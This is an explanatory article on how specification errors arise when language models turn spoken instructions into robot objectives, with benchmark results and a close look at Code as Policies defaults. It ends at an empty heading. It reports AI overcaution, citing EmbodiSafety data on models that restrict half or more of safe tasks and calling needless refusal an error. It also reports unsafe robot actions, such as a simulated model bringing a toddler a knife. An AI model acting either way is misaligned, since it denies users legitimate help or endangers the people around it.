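# How Specification Errors Enter When Natural-Language Instructions Become Control Objectives

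## The path from a spoken instruction to a motor command

A language-instructed robot takes its tasks in ordinary words, such as "move the novel onto the table". Motors can't act on a sentence directly, so software must first translate the task into a form that a computer can solve, such as a short program, a rule in logic, or a score for good and bad motions. The *instruction* is what the user says or types, before any system has interpreted it. The *formal objective* is the machine-readable version. A *specification error* occurs when the formal objective specifies something other than what the user wanted.

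Specification errors occurred before robots took spoken instructions, because engineers who write objectives by hand also leave things out. But an engineer who writes a speed limit into a program knows the limit is there. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, to write the objective from whatever the user says. A user who says "quickly" may never learn that software has turned the word into a number.

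### From words to motors

In its plainest form the path runs like this:

instruction → language model → formal objective → planner → controller → robot

The *planner* finds a sequence of steps or motions that meets the formal objective. Engineers often call it an optimiser when the objective is a score to maximise or minimise. The *controller* turns the planned motion into motor commands many times a second.

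| Layer | Receives | Produces | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The instruction, a prompt written by the designer (available functions, rules, examples) and some account of the scene | The formal objective | What the user had in mind and did not say; whatever the account of the scene omits |
| Planner or optimiser | The formal objective and a model of the robot and its surroundings | A list of steps or a path through space | The instruction; which parts of the objective came from the user |
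| Controller | The planned motion and readings from the robot's sensors | Motor commands | The instruction and the purpose of the motion |
| Robot | Motor commands | Movement | Everything above |

The user gives the instruction and normally sees only the resulting movement. Much of the trouble comes from the last entry in the planner's row. When the planner receives a speed limit, nothing indicates whether the user asked for it, the language model guessed it, or a programmer had earlier put it in a template.

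Working systems vary the scheme. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) uses two language models in the first layer, one to describe the motion and one to write the score for it. An optimiser then uses *model predictive control* (MPC), repeatedly optimising a short future motion against a cost function and carrying out only the first part. Some robots also have a *safety filter*, which alters or blocks commands that would break constraints written in advance.

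The current commercial version has a broadly similar structure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind reasoning model that takes in text, audio and live video, plans the steps of a task and calls lower-level components to carry out the movements. In one demonstration, it responds to a plain-language command by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, which then fetches a popcorn snack. The lower-level component can also be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that converts images and language into motor control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*), and in that case the last stage of the path contains no formula that a person could read.

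Speed is one reason for the division of labour. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the control loops of the systems it covers at one to three cycles a second, too slow to handle "move to the left" followed by "okay, stop". Hansen and Xu's model can work out the next step while the robot is still performing the previous one, which removes the pauses, but the motor commands still come from the layer below.

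### What a formal objective looks like

Most work translates the instruction into one of five forms. A *program* is code, usually Python, that calls ready-made functions for seeing and moving. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes these programs. A *planning goal* describes the desired end state, often in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), where the novel on the table becomes `(ontable novel)`. A *temporal-logic formula* states what must happen at some time and what must hold at all times. A *cost function* assigns each candidate motion a number for the optimiser to minimise. A *reward function* assigns a number to be maximised, either by an optimiser during the task or by a training process that shapes the robot's behaviour beforehand through trial and error.

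Cohen and colleagues give an example in linear temporal logic (LTL), the commonest of the temporal logics in this field. The instruction is "Go to the store on Main Street, and always avoid the parking lot." The formula is

◇(walmart) ∧ □¬(parking_lot)

which reads: at some time be at Walmart, and at all times be outside the parking lot. It is short and exact. It also contains a word that the user never said. On a street with one store that is harmless. On a street with two, the translation has made a decision.

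The forms differ in how much of the user's purpose they preserve. "Avoid the red room" can become a goal-like statement, *not in the red room*, or a list of moves: north, north, west, west, north, north. Both keep the robot out of the red room today, but only the statement still works after somebody moves the furniture, and nobody could recover the rule from the list. Cohen and colleagues describe the same loss in training data collection. Researchers often generate a robot's path from a formula and ask people to describe the path in words, but the path does not make the constraints behind it explicit, so the descriptions are ambiguous.

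### Two mugs and a laptop

A user tells a robot, "Bring me the mug from the desk, quickly." Two mugs stand on the desk, one of them full of coffee, and a laptop lies on the way to the user. The instruction is *underspecified*, meaning that several different formal objectives would satisfy it. It leaves gaps of different kinds, and a method that finds one kind can miss another.

There are two mugs and the speaker means one of them, so "the mug" is *ambiguous*, meaning it has two or more distinct plausible readings. "Quickly" is *vague* because it leaves a value open, and the possible values form a continuous range with no natural cutoff.

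The instruction also leaves out conditions that the user takes for granted, such as the coffee staying in the mug and nothing landing on the laptop. Each of these is a *missing constraint*. Cohen and colleagues distinguish semantic safety, such as carrying a full cup of coffee upright, from physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying within joint limits. Engineers commonly build physical safety into the motion software, where it applies to every task, but a rule about coffee is included only if a person or a language model has identified the need for it.

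The robot must also grip the mug with some force, keep some distance from obstacles and finish somewhere, in the user's hand or on the nearest surface. The instruction specifies none of this, so a prompt, template, library or solver supplies a value or convention, called an *unstated default*. Defaults are unavoidable and mostly welcome. *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark of robot-programming models, shows how much current systems rely on what designers supply. Across 12 models, success rose when the models could call human-written functions and fell as the benchmark removed them. Such functions also contain many defaults, though the benchmark result itself concerns competence.

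Suppose the language model writes `mug_2` into the objective. The planner receives the same name it would have received if the user had pointed at that mug. This is an *unreported choice*, in which one layer fills in something the instruction left open and passes it on as if the user had specified it. An unreported choice can be right, but nothing passed to the later layers marks it as something to check.

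The ambiguities in the example also depend on one another. If the user wants the empty mug, the robot can take "quickly" literally because there is nothing to spill. If the user wants the coffee, the robot has to choose its speed, tilt and distance from the laptop together. When separate layers resolve these ambiguities one at a time, each choice can be defensible and the robot can still swing a full mug over the keyboard.

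Robotics papers often use "ambiguous" for all of this. *SG-CoT* (2026), on robots that ask for help, applies it to "Get me something to eat", which many foods would satisfy. *Masked IRL* (2025), on learning rewards from language and demonstrations, applies it to "Stay away", which leaves out what to stay away from. Liang and colleagues apply it to "faster", which is vague by the definition above.

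### The set of permitted objectives

To distinguish these cases, let *u* be the instruction and *c* its context, meaning the objects in the room, the conversation so far, and the habits of the household. Let R(*u*,*c*) be the set of formal objectives consistent with *u* in that context. The user wants one member of the set, *r\**. The pipeline must pass the planner a single objective, *r̂*, even when *u* and *c* don't single one out.

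If *r̂* lies outside R(*u*,*c*), as when the objective sends the robot for a plate, the translation is faulty, and a careful reader who compared it with the instruction would notice. If *r̂* lies inside the set but differs from *r\**, the same comparison doesn't reveal the error, because the instruction allows what the robot is about to do. Missing constraints produce this second kind of error. For example, R(*u*,*c*) contains both objectives that keep the coffee in the mug and objectives that ignore the coffee, since the instruction rules out neither.

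The notation implies a somewhat more precise intention than users usually have. Hardly anyone who says "quickly" has a particular speed in mind, and *r\** is often a set of objectives among which the user has no preference. A difference between *r̂* and *r\** counts as an error only if the user would mind it.

R(*u*,*c*) depends on context as much as on wording. *SG-CoT* notes that a request for a cup is ambiguous when the scene holds several cups, and also when it holds none. R(*u*,*c*) has several members in the first scene and is empty in the second. A system can therefore sometimes shrink the set without the user saying anything more. *Masked IRL* gives a language model the command "Stay away" together with a human demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends away from the table and the shortest path does not, the model can infer "Stay away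 from the table." In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), the robot starts with no list of objects and inspects its surroundings for what the task requires.

That second method works only if the missing information is visible once the robot looks in the right place. In the mug example, a camera can show which mug is full. If neither the camera nor the rest of the context reveals which mug the user wants, the system has to ask a *clarifying question*, which is a question put to the user before or during execution to get missing information.

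### Errors of specification, perception and execution

A robot can fail to deliver the right mug because of an error in specification, perception or execution. Suppose the user wants the empty mug. If the objective specifies the full mug and the robot delivers it without spilling, the error is one of specification. If the objective specifies the empty mug but the vision software mistakes the full one for it, the error is one of perception. If the robot finds the right mug but drops it, the error is one of execution. A rough test is whether the error would still occur with perfect sensing and perfect motors. If it would, it is a specification error.

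A better translation of the instruction does not help a robot that misperceives its surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with each model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their environment, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this rate does not estimate how often it would happen in a real kitchen. But models that respond correctly to the written version probably already know not to give a toddler a knife.

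Perception errors and errors in interpreting the instruction are harder to tell apart when the language model itself processes the camera images. If it mistakes the full mug for the empty one and therefore writes `mug_2`, a perception error has made the objective wrong. Only a record of how the model interpreted the scene can distinguish this case from a wrong guess about what the user wanted.

### From SHRDLU to free-form English

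Computers took instructions in English long before language models, and the early systems were fairly good at reporting when an instruction was unclear. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes the system now known as SHRDLU, which controlled a simulated robot hand among toy blocks and had a vocabulary of about 200 words. In the sample dialogue, the user types "grasp the pyramid". There are three pyramids, so the program replies that it does not understand which one the user means, and does nothing. Three exchanges later, the user mentions "the pyramid" again. The scene still holds three pyramids, but the program accepts the phrase because its previous answer mentioned one of them.

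Elsewhere the program chose an interpretation and reported it. When told to find a taller block and "put it into the box", it printed "By 'it', I assume you mean" and described the block before acting. When asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes, it listed two numbered meanings, directly on the surface or anywhere above, and waited for the user to choose. It asked such questions when its rules produced several interpretations and none was clearly better. All this depended on a tiny world that was fully represented in the program. When a user typed the word "steeple", the program could not continue until the user defined it.

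Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas (2008), in *Translating Structured English to Robot Controllers*, approached the problem from the user's side, by restricting instructions to a fixed grammar in which each sentence had one translation into temporal logic. An algorithm then built a controller that provably satisfied the formula. In the notation above, the grammar reduced R(*u*,*c*) to a single member, but it could not ensure that this member was the one the user wanted. Someone who forgot to mention the laptop would get a controller that was provably correct for a task that endangered the laptop. Still, the omission was the user's own and could be found in the sentences they wrote.

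Writing a task out exactly can also cause problems. *Distill* (2026) draws on studies of tools that let non-programmers assemble robot tasks by hand. Users in those studies tended to include too much detail, which often hurt the robot's performance. If the task is to fetch the mop from the laundry room and somebody has moved the mop, the robot has to work out which parts of the specification it may change.

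Constantine Lignos and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (2015), loosened the restriction on wording. Their system generated temporal logic from natural-language input and gave the user feedback on tasks that no controller could achieve. Language models removed most of the remaining restriction. Cohen and colleagues point out that translation into logic had lacked labelled pairs of sentences and formulas to learn from, and that language models can manage with a few examples in the prompt. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) reports an evaluation on 150 instructions in five real-world environments, in which a language model turned complex and ambiguous free-form requests into LTL without task-specific training.

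People can now speak as they normally do, about places and objects that no programmer listed in advance, but a sentence no longer has a single translation into a formula. The proof that a controller satisfies its formula is as good as it was in 2008, but it doesn't cover the step from sentence to formula. Refusal is also no longer automatic. A sentence outside the grammar of structured English had no translation, whereas a language model will produce a plausible formula for almost any sentence unless its designers give it a reason to stop. Developers now have to measure whether it does stop. The safety benchmark that Parada announced with Google DeepMind's 2026 models measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model requests human intervention when it is uncertain.

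## What people leave out of instructions, and why

A language model that turns ordinary English into a formal objective has to supply whatever the speaker left out, and speakers leave out most of what they want. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in conversation usually cooperate, and that one rule they follow is the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. A person who asks a flatmate for coffee doesn't mention keeping the cup upright, because the flatmate already knows to.

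Stating an obvious requirement would change the message. "Bring me the coffee, and don't spill it" suggests that the cup is too full, or that the listener spilled the last one, because listeners assume that the extra words have a reason. So users can't repair an instruction just by adding everything obvious to it.

The maxim also depends on the speaker guessing correctly what the hearer knows, which is harder when the hearer is a robot. *Distill* reviews studies which found that people give robots indirect commands and tend to think in simple physical actions. But listing more movements doesn't add the missing conditions. For example, neither "bring me the coffee" nor "pick up the cup, turn round, come here" rules out spilling the coffee.

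### Why nobody can list every condition

Even a speaker willing to sound strange could not list every condition an instruction depends on. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the *qualification problem*. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) uses the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can always think of another requirement.

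Instructions for kitchen tasks also leave things out. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026), a benchmark of safe household planning, lists eleven hazards for microwaving one slice of potato on a plate, counting only those its simulator can represent. They include a metal spoon in the microwave, a metal knife on the plate, another plate made of metal, and an expired potato. The robot must also shut the fridge and turn off the stove afterwards.

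McCarthy's remedy was to reason by default, assuming there is no obstacle unless there is some sign of one. Any working robot has to do the same, but the finished plan usually contains no record of these assumptions.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had already described a related problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). To reason about an action in logic, a program needs to be told what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Someone who looks up a number in the phone book still has a telephone afterwards, but the program can't infer this unless somebody has stated it. With *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, listing everything that stays the same could take *mn* extra statements. McCarthy and Hayes named this the *frame problem*.

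Planning languages such as PDDL assume that an action changes only what its description lists, so the description doesn't have to list everything that stays the same. This lets a planner predict what will happen, but not which changes the user would mind. If the goal is an empty table, the planner can correctly predict that a plan will put the laptop on the floor, and the plan will still meet the goal.

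### Seven kinds of gap

Each command below has at least two reasonable formal readings. In the formulas, ◇ means "at some time", □ "at all times", U "until" and ∀x "for every x".

| Gap | Command | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | "Wash the cup" | ◇clean(cup1) | ◇clean(cup2) |
| Degree | "Move the lamp a bit to the left" | shift = 5 cm | shift = 20 cm |
| Order and timing | "Take Ana the tea and then Ben the post" | (¬post U tea) ∧ ◇post | ◇tea ∧ ◇post |
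| Scope | "Wash all the cups" | ∀x: cup(x) ∧ on(x, counter) → ◇clean(x) | ∀x: cup(x) ∧ in(x, house) → ◇clean(x) |
| Stopping condition | "Stir the sauce" | `while not thick(sauce): stir()` | `stir(minutes=5)` |
| Side effects | "Put the pot on the burner" | ◇on(pot, burner) | ◇on(pot, burner) ∧ □¬collision |
| Whose preferences count | "Make the room warmer" | minimise (T − a)² | minimise (T − a)² + (T − b)² |

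In the last row, T is the room temperature, a is the temperature the speaker likes, and b is the temperature another person in the room likes. If a is 23 degrees and b is 19, a controller heats the room to 23 degrees when its cost function counts only the speaker's preference, and to 21 when it counts both people's.

Words such as "the", "a bit" and "all" show where an instruction's reference, degree or scope needs settling, and researchers who translate instructions into temporal logic have classified such expressions. But no word in "Put the pot on the burner" points to the other things on the stove. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI agents that act in the physical world, describes a program that gets a moka pot onto the burner but hits another object on the way. It also reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated runs against temporal-logic safety rules. Robot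 policies (trained networks that choose the robot's movements) succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks but were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. Some of the unsafe episodes may be execution errors, since a robot can also hit something it was trying to avoid.

Instructions can specify the order of tasks too loosely or too strictly. In one of *Distill*'s hospital examples, a robot has to bring one patient medication and another patient dinner, and the request doesn't specify which comes first or whether the speaker cares. Even "and then" does not always settle the order, because people also say it when they merely thought of the second job later. For an instruction that is too strict, suppose a nurse tells the robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient, and the robot meets the patient in the corridor. A robot that follows the steps literally goes on to the room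 and then comes back. In the notation of the previous section, *r\** lies outside R(*u*,*c*), because the literal instruction excludes what the nurse would have liked best.

The gaps also overlap. "Wash all the cups" has a stopping problem too if people keep leaving dirty cups by the sink.

### How people handle an ambiguous reference

Asking can resolve an ambiguous reference, but people ask less often than one might expect. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. In each, an Architect who can see a target structure gives instructions to a Builder who places coloured blocks. They merged two existing sets of annotations, one marking expressions with several possible referents and the other marking questions.

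The conversations contain 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, so the players were willing to ask. But of 40 ambiguous expressions, the researchers found only one that was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. The players asked instead about missing task details, such as the colour of the blocks or which way a row should run.

Much of the ambiguity was harmless. When an Architect says "that's perfect", the Builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" refers to. In other cases the Builder guessed, placed the blocks and asked "like that?" One Architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the Builder picked the wrong block and had to redo the work.

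Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same conversations up to the same points. The human Builders had asked no relevant question about any of the 16 ambiguous expressions that referred to objects or places. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, generated questions about five of them, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so for three. The older Llama 2 did so for none, or for one or three when prompted to reason step by step. For "the previous one", a model's question listed the two possible interpretations to choose from.

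These numbers are weak evidence that models are more careful than people. The prompt told the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, one person judged whether the questions were relevant, and all the models are small or old by now. The study also did not measure whether the questions would have helped. The finding about people is more useful for robotics. People often work out what an instruction refers to by acting first and then asking whether they got it right, which works in Minecraft because a wrong block takes seconds to remove. Asking afterward is much less useful when a robot has already poured coffee into the wrong cup.

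### Safety conditions that nearly everyone shares

Nobody should have to tell a robot to turn off the stove after cooking. Several benchmarks now test whether models supply such conditions themselves, but the best-known early one, *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), mostly tests whether agents refuse hazardous commands. Of its 750 tasks, 450 are hazardous, most of them openly so, such as "Break the Vase". The most cautious agent refused 10% of the detailed hazardous commands, and replacing GPT-4 with any of three open models changed the average rate of refusal or deliberate failure by less than three percentage points. The models tested are now long out of date. Fifty longer tasks involve subtler risks, such as a burner left on, but the agent receives the safety requirement along with the task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) makes the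 same distinction between obeying a stated constraint and noticing an unstated one.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the problem of missing constraints. Its 161 simulated household tasks sound harmless but contain 388 risks. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate can see that the plate is dirty only after opening the cabinet, and it fails if it wipes the plate after putting the apple on it. Given a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.8% but only 42.5% safely.

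When Lu and colleagues gave the models the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o satisfied 91.2% of those that applied and Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 92.2%. The models had more trouble identifying the conditions on their own, partly because of limits in perception. Drawing boxes around the visible objects raised the share of hazards that Gemini 2.5 Pro named in advance from 47.8% to 65.7%.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks give less encouraging results on whether models follow stated conditions. The first version appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The second, introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), draws on hospital injury reports and robot safety standards, and has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with physical limits. Three leading models of the time identified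 the likely injury in the written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%. The best scores were 74% for judging the effect of a proposed action and 66% for judging the severity of the remaining risk. In the image test, models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

That last result seems to conflict with the finding that models follow the conditions they receive. The likely explanation is that some conditions leave the model more to work out. "Is the stove turned off?" concerns one switch, while "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" requires estimating the weight of everything in the picture. Writing down a missing condition therefore fixes the omission only if the model can tell when the condition applies.

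Hansen and Xu report that the Gemini robotics model of July 2026 is significantly better at following physical constraints. Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, the newest benchmark in its series, with that model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the benchmark's test of requests for human help covers unclear instructions as well as unclear scenes.

### Whether stronger models close the gaps

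Evidence from late 2026 partly supports one reply to the older results, which is that common sense improves with each generation of models, so missing constraints will stop being a problem without any specific fix.

Farag and colleagues removed perception from the problem by giving nine models an exact written description of each scene. The models judged 1,000 single actions and planned 243 household tasks. Judging single actions was fairly easy. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 92.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions. It also did best at planning, completing 78.19% of tasks safely, while the other models stayed below 65%.

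Some of that drop may come from small error rates compounding. The scenes contain 12 potential hazards on average, and a planner that handled each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would handle all 12 correctly only 78% of the time, so a model could get nearly every relevant fact about kitchens right and still produce an unsafe plan about one time in five.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,092 single images and 540 image sequences. For each, the model must choose a type of response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking for missing information or going ahead under constraints. It must also identify any risk and give a workable next step. A decision counts as complete only if all the parts are right.

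| Model | Complete decisions, images | Complete decisions, sequences | Went ahead when a safeguard was needed, images | Restricted a safe task, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 37.0% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 5.7% | 52.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 4.6% | 49.2% |

The newer models make better decisions overall, although GPT-6 Astra scores below GPT-5.5 on sequences. On single images, they rarely proceed without a safeguard when one is needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake even less often, but it also restricted three quarters of the tasks that were already safe. Claude Opus 5.5 still restricts about half of the safe tasks. Refusing to carry an ordinary glass of water, or insisting on a needless precaution, is also a specification error.

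Models can also recognise a risk and still fail to deal with it. In sequences that called for constraints, GPT-6 Astra failed to handle the risk properly in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk. Disagreement about the right answers explains only a little of the shortfall. Three further experts labelled a sample of the images without seeing the reference answers, and their majority vote matched the reference type of response in 94.0% of cases. The best of the leading models matched it in 72.6% of cases on the full set.

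Training on such tasks helps, but it can also make a model restrict more safe tasks. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on their own safety examples and raised its share of complete decisions on images from 37.3% to 52.2%. On sequences, the share of safe tasks that it restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%.

### Preferences that only the user knows

All these benchmarks need a reference answer, so they suit conditions on which people agree. As a rough test, a condition qualifies if a sensible stranger in the house would meet it without being told, such as taking metal out of a microwave. Farag and colleagues also count a cabinet left open after the task as a hazard, but whether it should be shut depends on whether somebody is about to use it. *Distill* gives a clearer example of private preference. A robot told to "clean the spill" with several cleaning supplies nearby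 cannot tell from the instruction that this user wants the mop and not the rag.

Better common sense doesn't help here. Let K be the set of objectives that respect the conditions nearly everyone shares. Common sense narrows the choice from R(*u*,*c*) to R(*u*,*c*) ∩ K. Suppose this leaves two objectives, tea with milk and tea without, and a share *p* of the users who give this instruction in this context want milk. A system that knows nothing about the individual receives the same input from all of them, so its long-run success rate can't exceed the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.6, the best possible model gets 60% of the cups right, and so does a much weaker one that always adds milk.

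Getting past that limit requires more information about the user, either from a question or from the user's past behaviour. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses past behaviour. Its robot watches which tasks a person does alone and which the person hands over, and a vision-language model rates the physical and mental demands of each. When a request is unclear, the system generates candidate tasks and multiplies a score for how well each task fits the situation by a score for how likely this user is to want help with it. It then suggests the highest-scoring tasks, and the user chooses.

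In Aliasghari and Nejat's example, a university receptionist says, "Hey robot, assist the student." The PARAssist system proposes escorting the student to the washroom, because this receptionist tends to ask for help when a task involves walking. Aliasghari and Nejat argue that general-purpose models can't resolve requests according to individual preferences. This applies only to models without the person's history, since PARAssist itself gives that history to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4. The history shows which jobs a person delegates, but not necessarily how the person wants them done, and a new user has no history. The system also models the preferences of the receptionist, not those of the student who receives the help.

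## Programs written from instructions

Most function calls in a robot program need a specific object or number. A language model that writes such a program therefore has to replace "the mug" with a specific object's name and "a bit" with a distance. Liang and colleagues, who built the Code as Policies system at Google in 2022, published its prompts along with the programs, so readers can see in detail how a model makes these replacements.

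### How Code as Policies works

The system used Codex, an OpenAI model that continues code. The prompt had two parts, hints and examples. *Hints* were mostly import lines that named the available functions, such as `get_pos`, which returns an object's position, and `put_first_on_second`, which picks up one object and places it on another object or at a given point. *Examples* were instructions paired with code that the designer considered correct. A list of the objects in the scene and the user's instruction, written as a Python comment, followed these two parts. Codex then continued the text with a program.

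One short prompt contained an example that translated "toward the left" as subtracting 0.3 from an object's first coordinate. Given a new instruction to move the red block "a bit to the right", the model wrote `get_pos('red block') + [0.1, 0]` and passed the result to `put_first_on_second`.

One prompt can't hold examples of everything, so the designers divided the work among several. When the main program needs to resolve a description such as "the left most block", it calls `parse_obj`. This function sends the description back to the language model with a different prompt, and the model writes a second small program that identifies the matching object and returns its name. Liang and colleagues explain on their project page that the function calls joining the prompts take natural language as their arguments, so the first program passes instructions to the second.

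The model may also call functions that don't exist. The system scans the code for undefined names, has the model write each missing function, and scans the new functions too. On 37 robotics programming problems, this raised the best model's pass rate from 81% to 95%.

A function that the model invents can add an assumption to the user's instruction. To select blocks above a certain area, the model used a function it had named `get_obj_bbox_area`, which multiplies the width and height of an upright rectangle drawn around the object. A square block turned by 45 degrees fills only half of that rectangle, so the program calculates twice its real area. This approximation is fine for most purposes, but the user who said "area" didn't choose it.

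### Where the numbers come from

Distances in these programs are in metres, so "5cm" becomes 0.05. Some values come from an example in the prompt, and the model supplies others.

| Wording | Value in the program | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "toward the right" | 0.3 | The prompt's example for "toward the left" uses 0.3, and the model reversed the sign |
| "a bit to the right" | 0.1 | The model's guess, smaller than the 0.3 in the example |
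| "faster" | speed rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | The model's guess, double the speed in the preceding code |
| "keep pole upright" (a cart balancing a pole) | both controller gains are 1 | The model's guess (a gain sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error) |

Liang and colleagues credit the model with "behavioral commonsense" for choosing values like these. Common sense explains why "a bit" is less than the distance in the example, but not why it is 10 cm, because the model had only the objects' names and no information about the size of the blocks or the table. Last Week in AI's *Robots That Write Their Own Code* describes a similar demonstration in which the prompt's example moved an object by 10 cm, and "a little bit" became 5 cm. Two cases can't establish a rule, but in both, the distance chosen for the user's request seems to depend on a number that a programmer wrote to illustrate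 something else.

The meaning of a direction word also depends on the prompt. "Right" adds to the first coordinate, x, in the table-top programs, but to the second, y, in the programs that set a robot's velocity or move its gripper. Each can be correct for its own robot, but an example copied from one prompt into the other would send the robot at 90 degrees to the intended direction, and Python would report no error. Neither version specifies whose right the user means, which matters when the user is facing the robot.

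The public demo by Liang and colleagues used a longer prompt, and a copy survives in *tabletop_ui.py* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. In that prompt, "to the left" means 10 cm, a third of the distance in the paper's example. A line of blocks "on the right side" is vertical and 30 cm long. Making a triangle "smaller" halves it. For "hide the blue bowl", the example code chooses at random between the yellow bowl and the green one. A companion file, *parse position*, also on Hugging Face, puts a triangle at the centre of the table if the instruction gives no location.

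The demo's robot could speak, and its programs had it announce some of these choices. It told the user that it would move 10 centimetres before moving the bowl, and it named the bowl it would use as a cover before hiding the blue bowl. It didn't mention the length of the line or the factor of one half. A user who hears a default announced can object to it, if there is time. But none of the examples shows the robot asking a question, so the model had no demonstration of this to follow.

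Liang and colleagues warn that bugs in a prompt make the model's answers unreliable, and the demo prompt contains one. An example instruction is to put the blue bowl on the yellow bowl on the green block, but the code beside it puts a yellow *block* in the middle. The spoken announcement then lists the objects from bottom to top but describes the order as top to bottom. Hugging Face's shorter version of the prompt, *tabletop ui*, omits this example.

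Parikka and Pieters (2025), in *LMPVC and Policy Bank*, adapted Code as Policies to voice control of an industrial robot arm, using a smaller model that runs on a local computer. Their system translated "move a little down" into a 5 cm movement. They consider this assumption reasonable and point out that designers can steer such assumptions through the examples given to the model. But a fixed example can't account for what is under the gripper. Moving down 5 cm may be fine above an empty bench, but it would drive the gripper into a pump 3 cm below.

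Their system keeps earlier code in the prompt, so users can easily correct a default. After the robot drew "a small circle" with a radius of 5 cm, the user could say "double the radius" without knowing what the radius was. The system can also make a default harder to see, because a user can record generated code as a new command, and later prompts then contain only a short hint showing how to call it. If the recorded code moves the arm by a guessed 5 cm, that number does not appear in later prompts that reuse the command.

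Programmers' own defaults work the same way. One handwritten command in this system moves the arm to a handover position, announces that it will release the item in two seconds, waits and opens the hand. The code doesn't check whether anybody has taken hold of the item.

### One wrong reading through nested functions

A default is at least visible in the program as a number. A wrong choice of object can be harder to find, because the code that made the choice has already finished by the time the robot moves. Slides from UT Austin trace the calls for an instruction to put the red block to the left of the rightmost bowl:

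1. The main program sends "the rightmost bowl" to `parse_obj_name`.
2. A second program looks up the positions of the three bowls, picks the one furthest to the right and returns its name.
3. The main program inserts that name into a new request, such as "a point 10cm left of the blue bowl", and sends it to `parse_position`.
4. A third program returns the coordinates of a point.
5. `put_first_on_second` moves the red block there.

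Suppose the user sits across the table from the robot and means the red bowl, which is on the user's own right. The second step uses the robot's coordinates and returns `'blue bowl'`, so the word "rightmost" does not reach the later steps. The third program receives a clear request about the blue bowl, and the 10 cm in it looks as though the user had asked for it. A stronger language model at this step would make no difference, because the text it receives contains no sign of a problem. The robot arm receives only a block to pick up and a point to put it on.

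The information is lost because `parse_obj_name` returns only one plain name from the set of objects that could fit the description, and that name is the same whether the set has one member or five. The calling program handles an empty result by announcing that there are no bowls, but it can't test for a second candidate that it never receives.

Keeping the candidates is not technically difficult. *The Text Adventure Development System* documents a parser for text games that keeps every matching object, asks "Which book do you mean", lists the options and accepts "the blue one" as an answer. A robot's functions could return a list of candidates in the same way, but the list would help only if they looked for candidates from both points of view.

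Liang and colleagues' table-top prompt supported only scenes where every object was unique, because the vision software couldn't reliably keep track of which duplicate was which. On a desk with two plain white mugs, the program would have had no reliable way to refer to the second one.

### What the system checks before a program runs

Code as Policies checks that a program contains no import statements, no special variables whose names begin with two underscores, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. It then runs the program with access to the approved functions.

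These checks protect the computer, but they don't cover the choice of object, the distance, the speed or what the robot might knock over. A program that swings a full mug across a laptop would pass all of them. Liang and colleagues' method assumes that every instruction is feasible, and they acknowledge that they "cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori".

They also always used the model's single most likely program. Software developers often sample several programs and keep one that passes tests, but they considered this impractical for a robot that has to perform a new task with no tests written for it. So if the second most likely program reflected a different reading of the instruction, nobody saw it.

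### What the success rates measured

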